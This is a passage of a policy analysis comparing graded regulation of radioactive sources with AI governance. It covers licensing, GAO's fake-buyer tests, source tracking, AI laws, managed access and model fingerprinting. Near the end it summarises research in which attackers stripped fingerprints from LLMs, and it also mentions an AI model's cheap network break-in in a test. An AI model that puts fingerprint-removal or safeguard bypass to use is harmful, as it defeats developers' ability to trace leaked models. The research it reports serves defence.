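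A scale based on attackers also goes out of date, because attacks get cheaper. RAND's amateur attacker has a budget of $1,000. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network at a median cost of $168. The conditions favored the model, so the result does not show that an amateur could now steal weights from a leading laboratory, but it does show that the sums in RAND's table no longer describe how dangerous an attacker is. The D value of cesium-137, by contrast, will be the same in ten years. A regulator who wrote SL3 into a rule would have to keep reassessing what a criminal group with a million dollars can do, and raise the required measures each time the answer changed.

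## Licenses and checks on who may hold or use

Licensing determines who may have a radioactive source, while security duties apply to people who already have one. US regulators grade licensing by hazard, as they do security duties. Anyone can buy a smoke detector, but the seller of a Category 2 source has to check the buyer's license with a regulator. AI laws in the United States and Europe mostly require developers to report or publish information, not to get permission. The closest thing to a license in AI is the access that some companies give to vetted customers.

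### From exemption to inspection

*Activities requiring license*, in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), bans making, owning, transferring or using byproduct material without a license or an exemption. Byproduct material is the legal term for most of the material in radioactive sources. The rules allow possession in steps.

| Step | Typical case | What the user must do first |
|---|---|---|
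| Exemption | Smoke detectors and other products with tiny amounts | Nothing; the distributor needs a license |
| General license | Certain measuring devices | Meet the conditions in the regulation; some users must also register |
| Specific license | Radiography, well logging, most cancer treatment | Apply, and wait for a regulator to approve |
| Specific license for Category 1 or 2 | Irradiators, teletherapy | Also show readiness to meet the Part 37 security rules before receiving material |

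A general license is permission written into a regulation. A company that meets the conditions is licensed automatically and receives no document in its name. A specific license names the holder and states which substances it may have, in what form and how much. An application to the NRC for a well-logging license costs $4,800, and the holder also pays an annual fee.

Regulators screen every new applicant for a specific license, and they visit the premises of any applicant they do not already know. They ask about the business, the building, the radiation safety program and the staff. A reviewer who suspects that an applicant is not genuine must alert the NRC's headquarters, which may pass the case to the FBI.

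After approval, license holders need an amendment to change what their license allows, and inspectors check how they work. Each year the NRC handles about 2,000 new licenses, renewals and amendments and carries out about 900 inspections.

The NRC now wants to move some users from specific to general licenses. *Material Changes* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a rule proposed in May that would create "standard general licenses" for portable gauges, fixed gauges, analytical equipment, laboratory tests and certain medical uses. Users would register, pay a fee and accept inspections, but they would not apply individually or request amendments. They would have to keep their stock below the amounts that require a specific license, which matters most for fixed gauges because many of them are Category 3 sources.

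### The seller's check

Licensing would do little if sellers did not check buyers' licenses. eCFR's *Transfer of byproduct material* requires a seller to verify that the buyer's license covers the type, form and quantity of material. The seller may read a copy of the license or accept the buyer's written statement that it has one. In an emergency, a spoken statement is enough if the buyer confirms it in writing within 10 days. The seller may also ask the regulator but does not have to. These methods date from the 1970s.

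For Category 1 and 2 quantities, NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013) replaces these methods with a stricter one. The seller must check the buyer's license with the agency that issued it or with the NRC's online License Verification System. For Category 1, the seller must also confirm that the buyer may receive material at the delivery address. If the system is down and nobody answers at the agency, the seller may accept a written statement but must confirm it by the end of the next business day. These checks cover about 11,000 transfers a year, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

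A forged license can pass the ordinary check, because the seller looks only at what the buyer supplies. The regulator should detect the forgery in the stricter check, because it compares the license with its own records.

### How the NRC and the states divide the work

Federal law lets the NRC hand over most of this licensing to states that sign an agreement with it. Before signing, the NRC must find that the state's program adequately protects public health and is compatible with its own. These Agreement States then issue licenses, inspect holders and enforce the rules. The NRC keeps authority over reactors, fuel facilities, federal agencies, and imports and exports. It also reviews the state programs and can take its authority back.

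Connecticut became the 40th Agreement State in September 2025 and took over 104 licenses (NRC, 2025). Indiana became the 41st a year later and took over 213 (Cassel, *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement*, 2026). Before Indiana's transfer, the states oversaw 14,916 of the country's 16,740 specific licenses (NRC, *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses*, 2026). With Indiana, their share is about 90 percent.

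The division puts inspectors closer to the hospitals and factories they supervise. But a buyer licensed in one state can order material from a seller in another, so a careless decision in one office can affect the whole country. GAO has tested the system several times by posing as a buyer.

### The 2016 test: an empty building

For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three fictitious companies and rented vacant space for each, without trying to make it look like a working business. Each company applied for a license to possess one Category 3 source just below the Category 2 boundary. One applied to an NRC office and the other two to Agreement States.

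The NRC office and one state sent reviewers, who found the safety facilities inadequate and the applications incomplete, and neither issued a license. In the other state, the reviewer accepted the company's assurances and handed over a license at the end of the visit. That state later found in an internal review that the reviewer had not followed all of its procedures.

GAO used this license to arrange one purchase and an altered copy of it to arrange another from a different company. Both sellers were ready to deliver, but GAO stopped before buying either source. Each source had an A/D ratio of about 9.9. Together they had a ratio of almost 20, which put them in Category 2.

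A reviewer failed to follow existing guidance by not looking closely at an empty building. The rules themselves also had a gap, because the two sellers who then each saw a license for one source had no way to learn that the buyer was ordering another.

Three applications are too few to estimate how often a fake company would succeed. If the true rate were one in three, however, someone who applied three times would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one license:

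1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

This assumes that each attempt is independent. In practice a rejected applicant might attract the FBI's attention, which would make the next attempt harder.

The NRC's response focused on the reviewers. According to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the state revoked the license and notified the sellers. The NRC trained its own staff and the states' staff, and told reviewers to stop presuming applicants act in good faith. In 2019 it updated its guidance to require an in-person visit to every unknown applicant, with questions about security. GAO accepted that this met one of its three recommendations. The other two, to track Category 3 sources nationally and to make sellers confirm Category 3 licenses with a regulator, remain open.

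### The 2022 test: no building at all

In its next test, beginning in 2020, GAO forged licenses instead of applying for them. It set up five shell companies with websites, claiming to be in four Agreement States, and gave the licenses to sellers. Two US companies accepted them, sent invoices, took payment and shipped Category 3 sources. GAO's investigators inspected the packages on arrival and refused delivery, so the material stayed with the shipper.

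When GAO was ready to buy from a company abroad, however, the seller contacted the state to verify the license. State officials saw that it was forged and called the FBI. US rules had not required the seller to check, and the company lost a sale by doing so. GAO used the case to support its argument that one call to a regulator can stop such a purchase.

The better site visits introduced after 2016 could not help here, because no regulator ever saw an application. The US sellers had relied on a paper document, as the rules permit, even though a buyer could forge it. Regulators had known about this weakness since at least 2007, when GAO altered a genuine license in an earlier test.

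The NRC replied that the public had never been in danger, and that GAO agreed the controls on Category 1 and 2 material worked and so had not tried to buy any. That is a fair argument for the stricter check. The NRC reminded sellers of their existing duties. It had concluded in 2008 that replacing some 20,000 paper licenses would be impractical and too expensive.

NRC officials told GAO that they could have ordered sellers to call the regulator immediately, but they thought neither the threat nor the consequences of an attack with Category 3 material justified an emergency order. They preferred to finish a rule already in preparation, which they expected to take until at least the end of 2023.

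### The rule for Category 3 purchases

The commission told its staff in December 2021 to begin work on the rule, and a year later the staff sent it a draft, but the rule never took effect. The draft would have extended the stricter check to Category 3, requiring sellers to use the online system or contact the agency that issued the license. It also would have barred sellers from supplying devices with Category 3 quantities to anyone who had only a general license.

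The commission's four voting members at the time split evenly. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) lists Christopher Hanson, the chair, and Bradley Crowell in favor, and David Wright and Annie Caputo against the main provisions. On March 8, 2024, the commission declared itself "unable to reach a decision", and NRC ended the work in April with *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024).

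Caputo (2024), in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*, made the fullest case against the rule. It would affect more than 4,000 license holders at a net cost of $23.1 million, and the staff had not quantified any benefit. A 2017 staff assessment had found that the data did not support extra controls, and a search of events reported from January 2017 to February 2024 found one involving a Category 3 source. She regarded GAO's findings as isolated failures in applying sound rules. Wright (2024), in *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability Rulemaking*, wrote that there was still no evidence of a threat that would justify the burden.

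The cost is the stronger part of Caputo's argument, but it is small for each holder, at less than $5,800. Whether it is worth paying depends largely on the harm that counts. Against Sandia's estimate of a $24 billion loss from a Category 3 dirty bomb in Manhattan, the rule would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such attack by about one in 1,000 over the period the costs cover:

$23.1 million / $24 billion ≈ 0.001

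If Sandia's estimate is ten times too high, the required reduction is one in 100. The rule appeared to have no measurable benefit partly because the NRC excluded economic damage.

The record of reported events is weaker evidence. A seller fooled by a good forgery does not know there is anything to report, so a fraudulent purchase would normally enter the database only after someone discovered it. GAO's purchases show that the method works, but not that anyone else has tried it.

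Little has changed since the vote. GAO (2024) reported that nearly all work on its recommendations about Category 3 had stopped, and as of March 2026 the NRC had not changed its position. The agency is still working on security features for license documents, such as codes that a seller could scan, but it postponed that work to improve the verification system first. It planned to resume testing in the summer of 2026 and finish by the end of March 2027. These features will protect Category 3 purchases only if sellers use them.

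### Checks that begin at a threshold

A graded system applies its strict checks only above some threshold, so anyone who wants to avoid them has a reason to stay just below it. GAO stayed just below the threshold in both tests. In 2016, GAO needed only two purchases to pass it, because each source was close to the threshold.

Lowering the threshold makes the check harder to evade but does not solve the problem. If the stricter check began at Category 3, a buyer could still collect Category 4 sources, but would need at least ten of them, and usually many more, to reach Category 2. Each extra purchase adds cost and gives a seller another chance to become suspicious. A threshold therefore works better when the amounts below it are so small that it is hard to collect enough of them.

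Regulators can also grade expensive duties more steeply than cheap ones. A monitored alarm for every Category 3 source would cost much more than a phone call to confirm that a license exists. The hazard of a source has little bearing on whether its buyer's license is genuine. A graded approach could therefore verify every license and reserve armed response and background checks for the top categories.

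Neither measure shows how much a buyer already holds. A seller who confirms that a license is genuine learns what the holder is allowed to possess, but not what it has bought elsewhere. For Category 1 and 2 sources, the NRC fills this gap with a national register that its verification system can check.

### What AI laws require

A license is easy to confuse with a duty to notify, a duty to publish, or an audit, but only a license makes the developer wait for permission, which an official can refuse. A duty to notify requires the developer to tell officials that a model exists or that something has gone wrong, and a duty to publish requires it to tell the public. In an audit, an outside party examines whether the developer has done what it promised or what the law requires.

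The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people's social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It regulates others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing. For some other systems, such as chatbots, it requires that users be told they are dealing with AI. Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier must assess whether it meets the act's standards. Suppliers usually do this themselves, but for some biometric systems, and for products like medical devices that already need outside certification, an independent body must approve the system. This approval is the closest the act comes to a license, and whether it is required depends on what the system is for.

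General-purpose models have their own two tiers. All developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. They must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, though most open-weight models are exempt from this requirement. The upper tier, models with systemic risk, usually begins at the compute threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before putting a model on the market.

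California's SB 53 also has two tiers. Every developer above the law's compute threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model, on matters such as the model's intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

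New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers, who will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

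| Law | Tell officials | Publish | Outside audit | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model within two weeks; serious incidents | Summary of training data | Not required by the act | No |
| California SB 53, large developers | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal risk | Safety framework; report on each new model | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, large developers | Registration; incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework | No | No |
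| Illinois SB 315, large developers | Similar to California and New York | Similar to California and New York | Yearly from 2028 | No |

These laws resemble the general license with registration used for radioactive sources. Anyone may develop a model if they meet conditions set in advance, and the authorities know who the largest developers are. But the regulators' enforcement powers differ. The NRC can inspect a registered user of a gauge and take the gauge out of use. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and its power to order a model withdrawn is probably the greater deterrent.

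Illinois's audits could add an outside check on companies' statements, which the other states lack. But the value of an audit depends on the standard it applies. If the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. The GAO tests showed a similar problem in source licensing. The US sellers followed a rule that was too weak, so an audit of their compliance would have found nothing wrong.

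Congress has not passed a law that requires a license to train or release an AI model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come close. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and bar them from releasing a system unless they comply.

China has something closer to a license. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion. Officials test the models before the services open, and much of the testing concerns political content. The rules cover only public services, so a model used only inside a company is exempt however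 dangerous it may be. China's system shows that a government can review models before launch, but not that it can grade them by physical danger.

### Proposals for tiered licensing

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, proposes three licenses, each covering a different party.

- Developers would need a training license for any model above 10²⁵ operations. They would have to submit plans for managing its risks, including how to shut it down.
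- Cloud companies and data centers would need a compute license if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and identify their customers.
- Companies building products on a licensed model would need an application license that states the purpose and the sector. Applications similar to earlier ones would receive automatic approval.

The compute license would require cloud companies to know their customers, as sellers of radioactive sources must. An independent, bipartisan commission funded by fees would issue the licenses. A board of experts could order a dangerous model shut down. The commission could also ban certain abilities, such as improving other AI systems, in any model, including those below the thresholds.

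The two thresholds can be compared. A data center running at exactly the compute threshold would need more than three years to reach the training threshold:

10²⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 1,160 days

That leaves a wide margin for a single site. But forty sites working together, each just below the threshold, could complete the training run in about a month if communication caused no delay. In practice it would cause some, because the computers have to exchange results constantly. This resembles GAO's test, since no one provider would see the whole training run. The threshold is also low in absolute terms, equal to about 100 of the Nvidia H100 chips that many companies bought in 2023. Thousands of operators might need a license, and the agency would have to decide how closely to inspect each one.

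The Future of Life Institute attaches duties to each of its five tiers.

| Tier | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Registration | Authorities approve an assessment that limits the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Authorities approve a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications |
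| 4 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

This approach is fully graded, because the kind of evidence required becomes stricter as the tier rises. The highest requirements may be impossible to meet. Nobody has formally proved that a large neural network can be controlled, so the Tier 3 requirement would act as a ban until someone did. The institute expects AI itself to make such proofs feasible. The duties for Tier 2 would also be heavy, because every country where a system was available would have to approve it. The institute put OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, in that tier.

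Supporters of licensing argue that a regulator can prevent harm only if it can refuse a license. Outsiders can criticize a developer's published safety framework, but none of the state laws lets an official stop a release because the framework is poor. The Future of Life Institute adds that companies in other industries must show that their products are safe before selling them, and that competition pushes AI companies to abandon voluntary promises. The case for licensing is stronger for open-weight models, because a developer can't take them back after release.

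### Objections to licensing

A license fee need not be large; the fee for well logging is $4,800. Preparing the evidence and waiting for a decision cost more. Leading AI companies now release models every few months, so a six-month review could outlast a model's time as a leading product, and it would delay useful work in medicine or security. Regulators could shorten the delay by reviewing only the models in the highest category, or by approving a developer's methods once and then checking changes, much as the NRC amends a license. Either way, they would have to decide which models belong in the highest category, and compute alone is a poor guide.

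Another objection is that licensing protects large companies from competition. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, critics pointed out that OpenAI would find a license easier to get than its smaller rivals would. Much of the cost of getting a license is fixed. A safety case that costs $5 million is 1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but all of the revenue of one that earns $5 million. Legislators in California and New York limited this problem by putting their heavier duties only on large companies, but a company with little revenue could still release a model that belongs in the highest category. Public money for testing small developers' models would be fairer, but neither ControlAI nor the Future of Life Institute includes it in its proposal.

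Doubts about whether a regulator could judge applications well are harder to answer. Radioactive source regulators had decades of experience, a short list of well-understood hazards and a checklist for site visits, yet one of three reviewers approved a license for an empty building. An AI regulator would have to judge test results and safety arguments from companies that know their models better than it does, and it would compete with those companies for staff. It might approve weak applications because it lacks expertise, or delay good ones out of caution.

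The failed Category 3 rule also shows why the default matters when officials cannot agree. The commission split, so the old rule stayed in place and sellers could go on accepting paper licenses. In a licensing system, a deadlock usually has the opposite effect, because an applicant without a decision has no license. A split commission would therefore block every new AI model, including safe ones. Legislators could set a deadline after which approval is automatic for lower categories but not for the highest.

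These objections are strongest against a broad license that covers thousands of developers and data centers, and weaker against one limited to the few models in the highest category, where developers are rich, applications are few, and a wrong decision could do the most damage. The proposals from ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute go well beyond such a limited license.

### Grading by user: managed access

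A license can also restrict who uses a dangerous ability, rather than who builds the model. AI companies already restrict use through managed access, in which they give vetted users abilities that they withhold from the public.

The clearest example is Anthropic's November 2026 release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An engineer looking for flaws in a hospital's network may need the same help that would be dangerous in a criminal's hands, so a single setting for all users would be too strict for the engineer or too loose for the criminal.

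OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their security teams. In April, OpenAI added a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests about security work, for users who pass further checks.

In source regulation, people without special training can hold a device under a general license because its design, including its shielding, protects them. Fable's safeguards do the same job, and access to Mythos corresponds to a specific license. Both versions belong in the same hazard category because hazard is graded as if protection had failed. Anyone who bypassed Fable's safeguards would have much of what Mythos offers, so the strength of the safeguards matters as much as the vetting.

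AI companies can withdraw access more easily than the NRC can. If Anthropic finds that a customer is misusing Mythos, it can end the customer's access immediately and review what the customer did. When the state in GAO's 2016 test revoked the license it had issued, it also had to tell the sellers, and it would have had to recover any source already delivered. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses this advantage.

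Regulators of radioactive sources know that vetting can establish who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend. In April 2019 police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radiography devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, meant to release their radioactive material at a shopping mall. An approved security researcher could likewise misuse Mythos, share an account or have a password stolen.

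The companies also set the conditions themselves. No US law specifies which organizations should qualify, how thoroughly a company must check them, or what a rejected applicant can do. A company has a reason to be lenient because it earns money from each customer it approves, but it also has a reason to be strict if the applicant is a competitor. The sellers in GAO's 2022 test also earned money from accepting a license, but they could at least have checked with a regulator whether it was genuine.

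Someone Anthropic rejects can still apply to OpenAI, and neither company has a duty to tell the other. Legislators could close that gap without licensing any model. They could set minimum checks for access to the most dangerous abilities and require companies to report fraudulent applications to one agency, which could then warn the other companies, as the state warned the sellers in 2016. These rules would cover only a few companies and their vetted customers, so they would cost much less than licensing every large training run.

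## Registers, tracking and transfers across borders

Licenses for radioactive sources usually do not list the individual capsules, so a regulator with only the license cannot tell whether the holder still has a particular source. Many governments therefore keep national registers of their more dangerous sources, and IAEA guidance covers what governments should tell each other when a source crosses a border. In AI, some governments keep lists of models and products, but nobody keeps a public register of who holds copies of a model's weights. The chips that train and run models are easier to track, and the US Congress is considering a bill that would make exporters verify where the chips are.

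### One source through the tracking system

Congress ordered a mandatory tracking system in 2005. In January 2009, about 1,300 license holders began reporting to the NRC's National Source Tracking System, which covers sealed sources in Categories 1 and 2. Under eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, holders who make, transfer, receive, take apart or dispose of a source must report it by the end of the next business day. The rule in the Federal Register (2006) also requires manufacturers to give every tracked source a unique serial number, so that officials can link all the reports about it.

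The table follows an imaginary iridium-192 source for industrial radiography, which starts at 3.7 TBq.

| Day | What happens | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manufacturer makes the source | Manufacture: serial number, substance, activity, date |
| 3 | Manufacturer ships it to a radiography company | Transfer: buyer's license number, address, expected arrival |
| 5 | Company receives it | Receipt: sender's license number, date |
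| 6–100 | Radiographers take it to job sites | Usually none |
| 101 | Company ships it back | Transfer |
| 103 | Manufacturer receives it | Receipt |
| 163 | Activity falls below 0.8 TBq, the Category 2 threshold | None; the system changes its status automatically |

The last date follows from the half-life of 73.8 days that the NRC uses.

The sender and receiver of a radioactive source report each shipment separately. If the expected arrival date passes without a receipt report, officials know which source to ask about and whom to call. A holder who wanted to hide a diversion during shipment would need the other party's help.

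The system is better at recording who has a source than where it is. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System* explains that holders need not report moves between sites on the same license, or most trips to temporary job sites. Lending a source to another company for a single day does require a report, because possession changes. A radiography source that spends three weeks on a truck is therefore still listed at its owner's address. Some countries have tried tracking sources with electronic tags. The National Academies describe a South Korean system that reports the position of radiography sources by satellite and mobile networks, and uses a radiation sensor to warn if someone separates the tag from the device. Vietnam received 30 units for testing in 2017.

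Every January, holders compare their stock with the register, and they must confirm by January 31 that the data are correct. They have five business days to fix any error they find, at any time of year. The yearly comparison is of little use for iridium sources, which account for about 97 percent of transactions, because a source made in February and returned in June is never in the holder's stock in January. It is more useful for cobalt and cesium sources that stay in one building for decades without generating reports that would reveal a loss.

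A source drops off the active list when its holder disposes of it, destroys it, exports it or reports it missing, or when it decays below the threshold. Officials can reactivate the record if a stolen source turns up or an exported one comes back.

### What the registers hold

In January 2021 the US tracking system listed about 80,000 sources, 52 percent of them Category 1 and the rest Category 2, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Responses to Questions from the Committee on Radioactive Sources* (2021). Most contained cobalt-60. About 1,400 license holders report to the system, by a separate NRC count. The NRC expects 17,825 reports a year, according to the Federal Register (2026), or about 13 per holder, which is a small burden for a system that covers most of the country's dangerous sources.

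The number of radioactive sources counted depends on who has to report them. The NRC counted about 40,000 in 2007 and 75,000 in 2020, but the earlier figure came from a voluntary survey, and the later one includes sources reported by the Department of Energy. The difference therefore doesn't show that the number of sources in the country nearly doubled.

Category 3 sources are not in the system. The NRC estimated in 2008 that the country had about 5,200 of them and has published no formal count since. That year it proposed adding 17,000 weaker sources and 3,500 license holders (Government Executive, *NRC to expand radioactive materials tracking system*, 2008), but it never adopted the change. The proposal would have more than tripled the number of companies reporting, which suggests that the cost of tracking depends more on the number of holders than on the number of sources. GAO has since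 asked Congress to consider ordering the NRC to track all Category 3 sources, but Congress had not done so as of February 2026.

Canada grades its register more finely. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *National Sealed Source Registry and Sealed Source Tracking System Report for 2025*, Canada tracks every movement of its 5,863 Category 1 and 89,376 Category 2 sources. It updates the register for another 107,599 sources in the lower categories once a year, using reports that holders already have to file. Canadian holders must report a domestic transfer at least 24 hours before it happens, whereas American holders report it afterward. Inspectors checked compliance with the tracking rules 72 times in 2025 and found problems in six cases, mostly with reporting periods.

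Canada's approach would be a cheap way to put Category 3 sources in the American register, but the two countries' figures are hard to compare. The National Academies committee asked the NRC why Canada, with about a ninth of the US population, reported roughly as many Category 1 and 2 sources, and why the split between the categories was so different. The NRC replied that it had no data on which to speculate. The Code of Conduct asks governments to harmonize the formats of their registers, and these unexplained differences suggest that much remains to be done, even between neighbors that use the same five categories.

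### Notice and consent at the border

The IAEA's Code of Conduct asks every state to keep a register of at least its Category 1 and 2 sources, and to tell other states promptly if a loss of control could affect them. The IAEA's *Guidance on the Import and Export of Radioactive Sources* (2012) adds a procedure for sales abroad.

| Step before export | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the buyer is licensed | Exporting government | Exporting government, or the exporter if the government allows |
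| Check that the importing country has a working regulator, a register and radiation laws | Yes | Yes |
| Consider past illegal purchases and the risk of diversion | Yes | Yes |
| Get the importing government's consent | Yes | No |
| Notify the importing government of each shipment | Yes, at least seven days ahead if practicable | Yes |

The importing government can stop a Category 1 shipment by refusing consent. For Category 2 it receives a notice, which gives it time to object but no formal veto. The IAEA's superseded *Guidance on the Import and Export of Radioactive Sources* (2005) recommended seven days' notice for Category 2 as well. The current guidance sets no procedure for Category 3, though governments may extend it to weaker sources or to large collections of them.

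The guidance, like the code, is not legally binding. By August 2025, 153 states had written to the IAEA in support of the code. The IAEA's *Import and Export of Radioactive Sources*, from February 2023, counted 130 commitments to the export guidance. These letters can have practical effects. Canada, for example, set up its register in 2006 to conform to the code.

The officials who handle these exchanges have run into practical problems. In early 2023, 103 contact persons from 76 countries discussed what to do when the exporting country had made no commitment, or when the importing country sent information late. They recommended, among other things, that importers tell the exporting country when a source has arrived. Much of the American system's value comes from this confirmation of arrival, which the international procedure apparently did not routinely include.

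### How often control is lost

Governments report losses, thefts and illegal sales to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, in which 145 states take part. From 1993 through 2025 they reported 4,626 incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material. The IAEA considers 359 of these, nearly 8 percent, likely to involve trafficking or malicious use (Physics Today, *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, 2026). The American Nuclear Society (ANS, 2026) counts 730 thefts in the same data, more than half of them during transport.

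In 2025, 34 states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024. The increase comes from late reports of older incidents, so it does not show that control is getting worse. Of the 147 incidents in 2024, three were likely connected with trafficking or malicious use, 123 were not, and there was too little information to classify the other 21, according to IAEA (2025).

The other 111 participating states reported nothing in 2025. Some probably had nothing to report, but others may have been unaware of a loss or chosen not to disclose it, so the totals are best read as a minimum.

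Canada's figures are more useful for judging a graded regime because they show the category of each missing source. In 2025 Canadian holders lost four Category 5 sources, and thieves took four Category 4 sources inside two portable gauges. None were recovered. Holders reported no losses from the 194,687 sources in Categories 1 to 3. A regulator would welcome that result, but it is weak evidence for tracking in particular, because Canada does not require tracking of each movement of Category 3 sources and none of those went missing either. Small portable devices are also easier to lose or steal. The longer record is less reassuring, as holders reported 107 sources lost or stolen and 25 found from 2021 to 2025.

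In August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration warned consumers about frozen shrimp from Indonesia after border officials detected cesium-137 in shipping containers. One sample contained about 68 becquerels per kilogram, far below the agency's intervention level of 1,200. Indonesian investigators traced the contamination to Cikande, an industrial estate west of Jakarta, where a metalworks had apparently melted a cesium source with scrap. By October officials had found contamination at 22 factories on the estate and cesium in the bodies of nine people.

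When someone finds a capsule with a readable serial number, officials can use a register to look up who had it last. A register could not help much at Cikande, because melting a capsule destroys it and spreads its contents through metal, dust and smoke. Radiation detectors at ports on another continent revealed the contamination. The Code of Conduct asks governments to encourage this kind of monitoring at scrap yards and customs posts, as a backup for sources that no register covers.

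### Lists of AI models and products

Governments have begun to list AI models, mostly when a company offers one to the public. In China, companies that file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration receive a filing number, which the service must display. The agency publishes lists of filed services and had approved 346 by the end of March 2025. A company that builds a product on another company's filed model can use a simpler local registration. Customers can check that a service is on the list, much as a seller of radioactive sources checks a license number.

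The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. A supplier must enter its name, the system's purpose, the countries where the system is available and whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled. The public can search most entries, but not those for police or migration work. The rules that include this duty were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. The act separately requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

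*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposes a broader register. Developers would register large models with the government and disclose, partly in confidence, how they built them. They argue that a government has little basis for deciding what to regulate if it does not know which models exist. A similar argument supports counting radioactive sources before setting further rules. Registration would also cost far less than licensing.

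These registers differ from the source tracking system in what they record.

| Event in the life of a source | Nearest event for a model | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Training passes a compute threshold | European Commission, within two weeks |
| Transfer | Developer puts weights on another company's servers | Nobody, as a rule |
| Receipt | That company receives the weights | Nobody, as a rule |
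| Disassembly | No close equivalent; fine-tuning makes a new version and leaves the old one | European Commission, if the change is large enough |
| Disposal | Deletion of the weights | Nobody, as a rule |

The largest gap is in tracking transfers. A developer that rents computing power may store its weights with several cloud companies. A regulator could ask both the developer and the cloud company to report each new location, with a serial number for the model and a yearly confirmation. This would be fairly easy for closed models, because the EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to keep a secure list of everywhere they store the weights. The reports would do little to track a model that anyone can download.

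An AI regulator would learn less from the yearly confirmation than the NRC does, because model weights can be copied. A hospital that finds its cobalt source in the treatment room knows that the source is nowhere else, but a developer that finds its weights on the right server has not ruled out copies elsewhere.

### Fingerprints in weights

It is easy to give a file a serial number by computing its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that is always the same for identical files. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a stolen model no longer matches its serial number once someone fine-tunes it or rounds its weights to save memory.

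Researchers have therefore tried to put marks into a model's behavior. The developer trains it to give an unusual answer to a secret question, and later puts the question to a suspicious service. Suppose an unrelated model would give the expected answer one time in ten. If the service gives the expected answers to eight such questions out of eight, the probability of a coincidence is:

(1/10)⁸ = 1 in 100 million

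This assumes that the questions are independent of each other. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 such fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, without making it less useful. The fingerprints also survived ordinary fine-tuning. A developer needs a large supply because the suspect learns each question once it is asked. With a large supply, the developer can also give each customer a copy with different marks, and so trace a leaked copy to its source.

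The fingerprints hold up much less well against someone trying to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and another group of colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods, acting as a dishonest company that runs the model and controls what its users see. They completely defeated all ten while keeping the model useful. Earlier tests had mostly covered changes that were not intended to remove the fingerprint.

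Model fingerprints can identify a careless copier, but a regulator could not rely on them to catch a determined thief. They also work only if the investigator can send questions to the model, and a criminal group running a stolen copy on its own computers will not allow that. The number engraved on a radioactive capsule can be filed off too, but a detector can still pick up the capsule's radiation without the holder's cooperation.

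### Counting chips

Chips fit the tracking model better than weights do because they are physical objects that can't be copied like files, and only a few companies design the advanced ones. Nvidia, the largest supplier, gives its chips serial numbers, and its data center chips since the H100 generation also contain a secret cryptographic key set during manufacture. A chip can use this key to sign a message, which proves that the message came from that chip and not from one with a forged label.

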